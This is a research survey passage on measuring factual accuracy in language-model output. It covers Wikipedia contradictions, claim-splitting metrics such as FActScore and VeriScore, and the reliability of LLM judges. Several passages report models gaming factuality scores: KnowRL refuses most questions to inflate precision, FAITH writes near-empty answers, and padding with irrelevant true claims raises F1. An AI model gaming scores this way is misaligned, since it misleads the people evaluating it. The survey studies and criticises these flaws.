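One Wikipedia table, for example, dates the French dukedom of Châtellerault 23 years too early, to the year its first holder was born. In a separate collection of 331 contradictions from important articles, 55 per cent involved numbers. Of these, 42 per cent were off by one, and many were dates. FACTOR's false sentences contain very similar errors, such as 1987 for 1985, so a mistake in the reference can look exactly like one a factuality test is meant to catch.

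History articles had the highest rate of contradictions (17.7 per cent), compared with 5.6 per cent for mathematics. These figures are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 3.3 per cent, and 23 confirmed cases are too few to divide among many subjects. The ranking is plausible, since history articles contain many dates, but the exact rates are doubtful.

Contradictions also affect the datasets used to train and test fact-checkers. In FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that includes tables, other evidence in Wikipedia contradicts 7.3 per cent of the claims labelled as supported. A checker that stops at the first relevant passage could mark these claims as either supported or refuted. Of the real Wikipedia sentences that Massarelli's checker could settle, it marked about 7 per cent as refuted by Wikipedia itself. Many of these were probably mistakes, since the checker's "refuted" verdicts were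 unreliable, but some may have been real contradictions.

Errors in a few per cent of reference facts hardly matter for older models, because far more of their statements failed, but they matter more for accurate models. In WildHallucinations, the evidence supported 92 per cent of GPT-4o's claims in 2024. If a model reached 97 per cent, its rate of unsupported claims would be about the same as Wikipedia's rate of contradictory facts. Software can't yet clean up the reference by itself. The best automatic system in Semnani's study ranked a contradictory fact above a consistent one only about three times in four.

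The web has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 unsupported claims from two models that could search the web. The models had misused correct evidence in 44 per cent of them, and 18 per cent came from web pages that contradicted each other. Two pages about the same Microsoft researcher, for instance, gave her different job titles.

### Why a verdict needs a date

A checker limited to an old copy of Wikipedia, such as FEVER's from 2017, can't find support for a true sentence about a later event. Checking against the live page would fix this, but the same text could then get a different score each time someone ran the test.

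Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, deal with this by labelling whether each claim was true on a stated date, which they also give to the fact-checker being tested. Their benchmark contains 1,913 claims from language models' answers to 85 questions about rumours on Japanese social media. For 46 per cent of the questions, the right answer could change over time. One is whether the Apple Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app, and the answer could change to yes at any time. The share would probably be lower for encyclopedia articles, which contain more settled history.

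A continuation test involves at least three dates: when the author wrote the article, when the model's training data ended, and when the tester copied the reference. If these dates are far apart, a model can lose points for a true statement. Suppose a model trained a year after the bridge closed continues the March story by stating that the bridge reopened in September. This is true, but a checker that relied on the rest of the story, which gives the June plan, would probably mark it as refuted. UHGEval carries this risk because it tests models from 2023 on news from 2015 to 2017, and a model might mention events after the article appeared.

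A checker could reduce the problem by accepting anything that was true either when the article appeared or when the model's training data ended. That would need evidence from both dates, which a single news article can't provide.

### Articles the model has or hasn't seen

FACTOR uses text its models had not seen in training, taken from Wikipedia articles held out of The Pile and Reuters news published after October 2021. Liang and colleagues instead chose older news for UHGEval because they wanted to test knowledge that Chinese models would already have.

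FACTOR's precautions worked for the models of the time but are now less effective. The articles that The Pile's makers set aside are still on Wikipedia, so a model trained on all of Wikipedia has probably seen them. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* states that the Reuters articles came from RefinedWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models. A developer who uses RefinedWeb may therefore train on the test articles.

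Testers can no longer assume from the date of the Reuters articles alone that a model did not train on them. Zhao and colleagues list the training cutoffs of 11 models without web search. Only GPT-3.5's cutoff is before October 2021, and most of the others are in the second half of 2023 or later. These dates don't prove that any of the models trained on the articles.

The two choices measure different abilities. If the bridge story is in the training data, a model can write "9,000 vehicles" because it has stored the figure, perhaps along with the whole sentence. If the story is new, the model can only estimate the figure from the prefix and what it knows about similar bridges. A high score therefore shows good recall on old news, but on unseen news it comes from good inference, helpful prefixes or lucky guesses.

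When a model writes freely about news it hasn't seen, it should often leave out specific numbers. FACTOR doesn't allow this, since the model has to rank four sentences that all contain specific details. A model can score well by ranking likely details above unlikely ones, but a journalist would not want it to include those details in an article.

The difference matters most when researchers compare models, because one model may have memorized the articles and another may not. A fairer test would use stories published in the same newspaper before and after each model's training data ended. The drop in score between the two periods would give a rough estimate of how much the model relied on memorized news, if the stories were equally difficult.

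HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, tests facts that the model has probably seen but asks new questions about them each time. Scores on the short questions varied by only about one percentage point between runs, so changing the questions did not make the results unstable. A continuation test can't easily use this method, because a model that has memorized an article can recite the rest from its opening. Rewording the prefix would make direct copying harder.

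### Plausible news that nobody can verify

A news opening rarely determines what comes next. An article that opens with a bridge closure might go on to describe the cracks, quote a councillor or explain the diversion. The model's continuation may be about something the article doesn't cover.

Some sentences in a continuation can't be verified against the rest of the story. "Drivers complained about the diversion" is very likely to be true, even if nobody wrote it down. "Councillor Ann Pike said the closure had cost shops £40,000" is almost certainly invented if the model has no source for it. Counting both as errors is too harsh on the first sentence, but excluding both from the score means the second goes unpenalised.

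Even a careful search leaves many claims unsettled. Niwa and colleagues gave annotators about nine web pages per claim, all from a list of 1,397 approved sites, such as those of government offices and newspapers. Only two claims had no pages. Three people judged each claim, and if one of them found clear evidence, that normally settled it. Even so, 29 per cent of the claims were labelled "not enough info".

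The treatment of those claims has a large effect on the score. The annotators labelled 929 claims as supported, 250 as refuted and 559 as unsettled:

Counting unsettled claims as errors: 929 / (929 + 250 + 559) = 53 per cent

Leaving unsettled claims out: 929 / (929 + 250) = 79 per cent

The 25-point gap comes only from the counting rule. These claims are about rumours rather than ordinary news, but an invented news continuation may be even harder to verify because its details may never have appeared anywhere. Publishing all three counts would let readers apply either rule. A separate count of invented quotations and exact figures would also help, since these are the unverifiable details most likely to be false.

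### Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data

Bang and colleagues' HalluLens defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or with the text the user supplied, whether or not the output is true. Suppose that late in 2024, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. This is a factual error, since Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it agrees with the training data.

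Most developers don't publish their training data, so HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a substitute. One of its tests, LongWiki, asks 250 questions that need at least a paragraph to answer. A language model splits each answer into claims and compares each claim with five Wikipedia passages. HalluLens doesn't use web search because a search could return facts from after the training data ended. Wikipedia supported 71 per cent of GPT-4o's claims and 38 per cent of those from Mistral-Nemo, the lowest score of the 13 models.

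Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object in *HALLUHARD* that a long answer can draw on many sources, even when the question comes from Wikipedia. A model might have learned a detail from a newspaper or a book, so its answer can contradict a Wikipedia article without contradicting the training data. In the bridge example, a model that had learned the year 1931 from a local history website would be faithful to its training data but contradict the bridge's Wikipedia page.

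In *HalluLens*'s check of 500 claims, people searched Wikipedia for the claims that the five passages did not settle, and only 5 per cent of the 500 remained unverifiable. Knowledge missing from Wikipedia therefore seems to be a fairly small problem for questions based on Wikipedia. *HalluLens* also suggests that developers use a copy of Wikipedia that matches their own training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adds that restricting the questions to Wikipedia makes the assumption about training data "a documented approximation rather than an implicit one".

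This reply works less well for strong models. If the 5 per cent applied equally to every model, it could account for about a sixth of GPT-4o's unsupported claims (5 of 29 points) but only a twelfth of Mistral-Nemo's (5 of 62). For a model with 95 per cent of its claims supported, it could account for all the unsupported ones. The 5 per cent also leaves out cases like the bridge's opening year, where Wikipedia has an answer but the training data contains a different one.

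Ordinary checking errors are currently a bigger problem for HalluLens. For 15 per cent of the claims, the five passages lacked evidence that people could find elsewhere in Wikipedia. Overall, the automatic verdicts matched human verdicts only 77 per cent of the time.

HalluHard instead checks claims against the sources the model cites. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, and a second language model asks follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, and a judge checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. The judge opens full documents where necessary, because short search-engine extracts can leave out the relevant passage. On about 120 claims from research questions, it agreed with people about the content 88 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for an older checker that reads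 only the extracts. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when the study began, made unsupported claims about 30 per cent of the time with web search and 60 per cent without it.

Citations make claims easier to check but don't solve the problem Fan and colleagues raise. A real source that supports a claim may never have been in the training data, especially if the model found it through web search. A model can also reproduce a fact correctly from its training data and cite the wrong source for it. Citations are also a poor fit for prefix tests, because a base model continuing an encyclopedia article has no instruction to cite anything.

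*HALoGEN* (2025) provides more direct evidence by tracing several kinds of false statements back to training text. OLMo, whose training data is public, invented 73 different software package names, and 28 of them appeared in that data. Many such names belonged to something else, such as a file within a project, so the model was still wrong to present them as packages. When models described meetings between historical figures who could never have met, the two names rarely appeared in the same training document. When Llama models named the wrong university for a US senator, a large web collection that probably resembles their training data usually contained the right one.

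These results suggest that the objection matters less for facts about people, which are common in Wikipedia continuations, than for the names of software packages. The results cover only a few kinds of error, and the researchers had to guess what the training data contained for most of the models.

Open models allow a better test. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds matching passages between an OLMo model's output and its full training data (3.2 billion documents for the largest version). Researchers could use the tool to search for each OLMo claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. A person would still have to read the matches, because a document can share a phrase with a claim without supporting it. The share of these claims that the training data did support would show how often HalluLens wrongly counts knowledge from other sources as hallucination.

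## Judging long continuations claim by claim

The tester has to decide how much text each verdict covers. One verdict per sentence suits short claims like FEVER's, but sentences in longer texts contain several facts. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

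A strict checker fails every sentence that mixes supported and unsupported claims. A biography with one wrong date in each sentence scores zero, the same as one that is entirely invented. A "partly supported" label would separate them, but Min and colleagues warn that such a label is subjective and can lead to low agreement. A single verdict on a whole passage is even cruder, because one error among thirty facts fails the passage. Since 2023, most work on long text has therefore split it into claims and judged each one.

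### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min's group defined the FActScore of a text as its factual precision, the share of its claims that a chosen reference supports:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

A model's score is the average over all the texts it writes, excluding refusals. The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT drafted a list of the claims in each biography, annotators corrected the list, and other annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT 58.3 and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5.

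This cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. One language model splits the text into claims, a search program finds Wikipedia passages for each claim, and another model reads the passages and the claim and answers "True or False?".

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the method beyond biographies. It rewrites each claim to clear up vague references, drops claims that seem irrelevant to the request, and looks for evidence with Google. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that the relevance check removes some claims worth checking and that SAFE splits text too finely. From a text about Longwood House, for example, it produced separate claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

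Song and colleagues' method, VeriScore, extracts only *verifiable* claims. Each describes one event or state, with whatever details of time and place a reader needs to identify it. A model processes the text one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before and one after as context so that it can replace pronouns with names. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, and a model compares the claim with up to ten results.

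Three raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. However, the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the content the raters disliked.

SAFE and VeriScore split the same text very differently. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on 380 model responses with an average of 31 sentences. SAFE checked 94 claims per response and VeriScore 34, so 80 per cent precision under one method is not comparable with 80 per cent under the other.

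### One paragraph split into claims

Suppose a prefix states that the astronomer Edith Marlow founded the Harwick Observatory in 1898 (both are invented). A model continues:

"She paid for its 30-centimetre telescope and discovered two comets there. The observatory closed in 1915 and reopened in 1921 under her nephew. Few places are lovelier on a summer evening. 'It was her whole life,' he told a reporter. In 1954 the council bought the building and"

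The text stops there because the model has reached its length limit. A tester checks it against a full history of the observatory:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Edith Marlow paid for the Harwick Observatory's 30-centimetre telescope. | supported |
| Edith Marlow discovered two comets at the Harwick Observatory. | refuted (she discovered one) |
| The Harwick Observatory closed in 1915. | supported |
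| The Harwick Observatory reopened in 1921. | supported |
| Edith Marlow's nephew ran the observatory when it reopened. | unverifiable |
| Edith Marlow's nephew told a reporter that the observatory was her whole life. | unverifiable |
| The council bought the observatory building in 1954. | supported |

The sentence about summer evenings is an opinion and produces no claim. Four of the seven claims are supported, so the factual precision is 57 per cent. A strict checker that gives one verdict per sentence would fail all three complete factual sentences.

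The score also depends on how the text is split into claims. A finer splitter might turn the first claim into three: the observatory had a telescope, it measured 30 centimetres, and Marlow paid for it. That would make six supported claims out of nine, or 67 per cent, for the same text.

A splitter can also introduce claims that are not in the text. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) therefore scores splitting methods by how many of their claims the original text supports. This measure, DecompScore, needs no outside reference because it tests only the splitting.

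### What changes for a continuation

FActScore and SAFE were made for answers to requests, where the request usually makes the subject clear. In a continuation, "she" may refer to someone named only in the prefix. FActScore's splitter leaves pronouns as they are and has produced claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game." VeriScore's window would solve this for the Harwick text if it included the prefix, but it could miss a name from five sentences earlier. The splitter should therefore read the whole prefix but extract claims only from the continuation, so that the model doesn't get credit for facts the tester supplied.

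Rewriting a claim to stand alone can add too much detail. If the splitter writes "Edith Marlow, the British astronomer who founded the Harwick Observatory in 1898, discovered two comets there", a mistake in any of the added details could make the whole claim count as false, and the verdict would not show which detail was wrong. *Molecular Facts* (2024) recommends adding only as much as a reader needs to avoid confusion. *DnDScore* (2024) pairs each short claim with its stand-alone version.

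Plausible invention is harder to handle. Song's annotators compared 320 claims from model responses with Google results, which supported 55 per cent, contradicted only 3 per cent and left 42 per cent unsettled. VeriScore counts both contradicted and unsettled claims as "unsupported", so the nephew's invented quotation would lower the score.

In one of Song's tests, the researchers took ten paragraphs from each of 20 non-fiction books published in 2023 and 2024, and told models to continue them in an objective and factual way. GPT-4o had the highest VeriScore, 70.9 out of 100, and Gemma-2B the lowest, 25.1. Many unsupported claims, such as the claim that Germany is "maintaining its competitive edge", summed up a career or a historical trend. A single search result is unlikely to confirm such a claim, and the researchers could not tell whether these claims were hallucinations.

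Another problem is that continuations can stop mid-sentence, since testers usually fix the length in tokens. Dropping the last sentence removes little from a 256-token continuation, but a 20-token continuation may contain nothing else. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) counts unfinished text as entailed if some sensible way of finishing it would produce a sentence that the evidence implies. (Here "prefix" means the model's unfinished output, not the tester's opening.) "In 1954 the council bought the building and" passes this test, because a true ending is still possible.

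To build test data, Harary and colleagues took summaries in which the position of the first error was known. Cutting a summary anywhere before the error gave a consistent fragment, and cutting it after the error gave an inconsistent one. They then trained a small model with 1 billion parameters on similar fragments. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for detecting inconsistent fragments:

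| Checker | Edited news summaries | Errors that models made themselves |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, an existing checker | 72.9 | 33.3 |
| Harary's model before training on fragments | 69.8 | 27.5 |
| Harary's model after training on fragments | 78.1 | 47.6 |

The training helped most with fragments cut within roughly the first third of a sentence, where it raised F1 from 4.9 to 27.0, which is still low. A tester could use the model on a nearly complete last sentence, but would do better to discard one that has barely begun. Harary's model also received the source document, whereas someone testing continuations may first have to find evidence for half a sentence.

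A continuation can also drift into opinion or fiction. VeriScore found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's book continuations but 0.03 in the stories GPT-4 wrote from fictional premises. If a news continuation turns into a story, its precision may be based on one or two claims, or be undefined because there are none. Testers need to report how many claims each text contains and decide in advance how to score a text without any.

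### Precision, recall and padding

Factual precision has the same weakness as Massarelli's "per verified" scores, because a model can raise it by writing less. SAFE and VeriScore add a measure of quantity. With S supported claims out of T, the formulas are:

Precision = S / T

Recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. Suppose a text has 16 claims, of which 12 are supported, and K is 20. The first row shows its scores, and the other rows show what happens if the model writes differently:

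| Text | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 12 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Only the five safest claims | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Original, with four true claims restated | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Original, with eight true claims on another subject | 20 of 24 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

F1 penalises the very short text, as intended, but it also rewards padding, even though the padding in both texts adds no information about the subject. Recall at K measures only how many supported claims a text has, so any 20 supported claims earn full recall.

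Base models are particularly prone to repetition, and removing identical claims does not catch reworded copies. Min's annotators had a separate label for irrelevant claims, which counted against the system's score. The automatic version of FActScore checks only whether each claim is true.

The choice of K also affects F1. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims per response across all the tested models for a given type of text. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, describes K as the median number of *supported* claims. That number is normally lower, so the same text gets a higher recall. Under either rule, adding a model that produces many claims can lower every other model's score.

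Rewarding length creates another problem because errors become more common later in a text. Min's group divided biographies by position and found that precision was significantly lower in the later parts for all three systems. They think the likely reasons are that biographies usually begin with facts that are common in training data, such as nationality and profession, and that an early mistake can lead to others.

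A checker that reads only the first sentence of a continuation, like the released FactualityPrompts code, probably makes a model look more accurate than its full text would. The prefix also often states the easiest facts already, so even the start of a continuation may be as hard to get right as the middle of a biography. Comparing models at the same length and reporting precision by position would show both effects.

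### Five training methods tested again

Several developers have used scores of this kind to train models. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published in October, tried to reproduce five such methods. They first followed each paper's own set-up as closely as they could:

| Method | What the training rewards | Result in the original set-up |
|---|---|---|
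| FLAME | higher factual precision | Biographies improved by 2.6 points (published: 5.6), but the model won only 37.7% of comparisons for helpfulness (published: 51.2%) |
| FactAlign | F1 above the model's own average, plus correct sentences | The released model gained 2.7 points, but a retrained one lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | correct short answers, with some credit for refusing | The released model's score rose much as published, because it refused most questions |
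| FactGRPO | S / (1 + T), plus a small reward for relevance | Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points (published: 21.2) |
| FAITH | answers that fit an estimate of what the model knows | Precision rose by 0.3 points (published, without the method's retrieval stage: 1.2) |

None of the published results was fully confirmed. KnowRL shows that precision alone can be misleading. On 500 factual questions, its precision rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two, because it refused 93 per cent of the questions and precision excludes refusals.

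Amatya and colleagues then trained all five methods on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared them on four tests. Two used short questions. The others asked for biographies and for answers to general factual requests, a set called Alpaca-Fact, both scored with VeriScore. The table gives the number of claims per biography and the other results in per cent, before and after a language model filtered out claims irrelevant to the request:

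| Model | Claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Filtered precision, biographies | Filtered F1, biographies | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | Filtered precision, Alpaca-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
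| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 | 62.4 | 47.1 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 9.7 |

No method was significantly better than the untrained model overall, with two exceptions on biographies after filtering. FAITH had significantly higher precision, but its biographies were about three words long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average. FactGRPO's F1 was 1.7 points higher, a gain that was significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23. On TruthfulQA, FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy and FactGRPO about 18.

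These results don't prove that the methods fail at full scale. The researchers trained each one only once, on a fairly small model, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. FactGRPO received about a tenth of the training used in its published version.

The filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for every model that wrote at length. More than a third of these models' biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model said it had no information, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. The response scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. A base model continuing an article could raise its score in the same way by switching from the article's subject to one it writes about more accurately.

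Changing the reference had a larger effect. VeriScore had used web search, so the researchers checked the biographies again against each person's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about twenty percentage points for the models that wrote at length, and from 35.1 to 14.0 per cent for the untrained model. Wikipedia supported two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. FLAME and FactGRPO, which had ranked just below the untrained model, now ranked above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant.

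Scores also depend on how responses without a claim are counted. FAITH's score on Alpaca-Fact was 10.1 per cent with those responses counted as zero, and leaving them out would raise it to 78.1 per cent. Splitting responses into claims is also unstable. Two runs of VeriScore on the same responses produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

### How often judges agree with people

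To check VeriScore's verdicts, two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. They decided that 24 were not claims. When the two agreed, VeriScore gave the same verdict 84 per cent of the time. It was right on 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected, so the precision scores above are probably too low. Similarly, the relevance filter was right on 99 per cent of the claims it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed, so the drop of 4 to 15 points is an upper limit.

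The two people agreed with each other on only 78 per cent of the claims, with a kappa of 0.50, so some of VeriScore's apparent errors must come from claims that are hard for anyone to judge.

A judge can also get the average right while misjudging many individual claims. Min and colleagues report that their automatic FActScore comes within 2 points of the human score, but only if you choose the best version for each system. A version based on LLaMA was off by 0.4 points when scoring ChatGPT and 9.9 when scoring PerplexityAI. As a judge, ChatGPT was more accurate than LLaMA on single claims, yet its average was less accurate for two of the three systems because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, while LLaMA's mistakes largely cancelled out.

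Wang's group tested whole pipelines against human labels for sentences from three collections. They reported *balanced accuracy*, which gives supported and unsupported sentences equal weight, so guessing scores 50 per cent. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, SAFE scored 53.5 per cent and VeriScore scored 64.5 per cent.

ElementCheck, the group's own method, splits only complicated sentences and checks simple ones whole. Its balanced accuracy was 64.8 per cent, about the same as VeriScore's. On sentences that both methods covered, it was better at separating supported, refuted and unverifiable ones (57.1 per cent against 51.8), though still far from reliable.

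In one experiment, ElementCheck recognised more unsupported sentences by searching again than by collecting more results. A version with a single search recognised only 16 per cent of them. Doubling the number of search results lowered this to 11 per cent, while rewriting the doubtful parts as new claims and searching for those raised it to 52 per cent.

### Splitting the text or reading it whole

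Splitting takes time and money, and a judge may not need it. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) compared four sets of instructions. Depending on the instructions, the judge split the answer into claims, read it whole with a list of criteria, split the *reference* and checked how much of it the answer covered, or split both. It always received the reference and gave one label: supported, partially supported or unsupported.

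The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two answers per question. One answer was always an exact copy of the reference. For TruthfulQA, the other was a wrong answer, usually a common misconception. For ASQA and QAMPARI, whose questions have several correct answers, it contained only the first half of them. These are GPT-4.1's results, with accuracy in per cent:

| Instructions | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI | Tokens per ASQA answer |
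|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 97.8 | 56.5 | 92.8 | 475 |
| Read the answer whole | 96.8 | 72.0 | 99.8 | 410 |
| Split the reference | 97.3 | 93.3 | 99.5 | 526 |
| Split both | 98.0 | 80.3 | 98.8 | 701 |

On ASQA, all four judges tested did 7 to 16 points better when they read the answer whole than when they split it into claims, and they used fewer tokens. Splitting the answer can miss omissions because every claim in an incomplete answer can be correct. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16 per cent of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the answer, compared with 87 per cent when it split the reference. On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers were false, splitting the answer worked at least as well as reading it whole.

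In a continuation, an omission is usually not an error. The Harwick text isn't false just because the original article went on to describe the dome. Splitting the original continuation into claims would penalise the model for choosing different facts, so the ASQA result is a poor reason to stop splitting the model's text.

Zhang found a similar pattern in a small check, labelling 60 answers by hand and accepting nine ASQA answers that were correct but incomplete. For all three judges, splitting the answer matched these labels on one or two more answers than reading it whole. Splitting the reference matched the fewest. These results all come from fairly short answers with the reference supplied, so they do not show how the designs compare on a long continuation whose evidence the judge must find.

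### Missing from the reference or contradicted by it

A judge's verdict also depends on how its instructions define an error. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) put 300 questions from three datasets to three small open models and collected 900 answers. A person labelled an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference or contained a false specific claim, and could look beyond the reference when necessary. A second person labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.81.

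Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different instructions. One version followed a faithfulness standard, which treats anything the short reference doesn't support as a hallucination. Another asked for factual correctness and told the judge to distinguish missing information from contradiction. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human labels, as a range over the three models that wrote the answers:

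| Judge | Faithfulness instructions | Correctness instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 to 0.38 | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.47 |

Under the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5.4 had the most extreme result, flagging 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human annotator had accepted. Under the correctness instructions, it flagged only 40 of them, but it also missed 17 real errors. Claude Opus 4.7's judgments hardly changed, probably because it had applied the faithfulness instructions less strictly. With the correctness instructions, Llama-3-8B missed far more hallucinations in all three models' answers, and its agreement with the human labels fell for two of the models.

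Most of the false alarms came from correct answers with extra details. Removing these details reduced the share of correct answers flagged under the faithfulness instructions from 53 to 23 per cent. An entailment model, like the one in FactualityPrompts, was even stricter. At its normal threshold, it wrongly flagged 468 correct answers and missed only six hallucinations. The references here were short answers, so using an entire Wikipedia page as the reference would probably cause fewer false alarms, but a continuation also adds more detail than an answer.

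A judge that agrees well with people overall can still distort a comparison if it is biased towards one side. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of true or deliberately false facts to write up as sentences. Judges then rated how closely each text followed its input on a scale from 1 to 5. Kimi K3 rated texts based on false facts 0.05 points lower than texts based on true ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratings of the same texts showed a gap of 0.18 points.

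On 108 new examples, DeepSeek's weighted kappa with human raters fell from 0.56 to 0.35, while Kimi's stayed at 0.71. DeepSeek had seemed acceptable earlier, when 81 per cent of its ratings were within one point of the human ones. A similar bias could distort the gap between true and false prefixes in a continuation test. Labelling a sample from each group by hand would show whether the judge makes more mistakes on one group.
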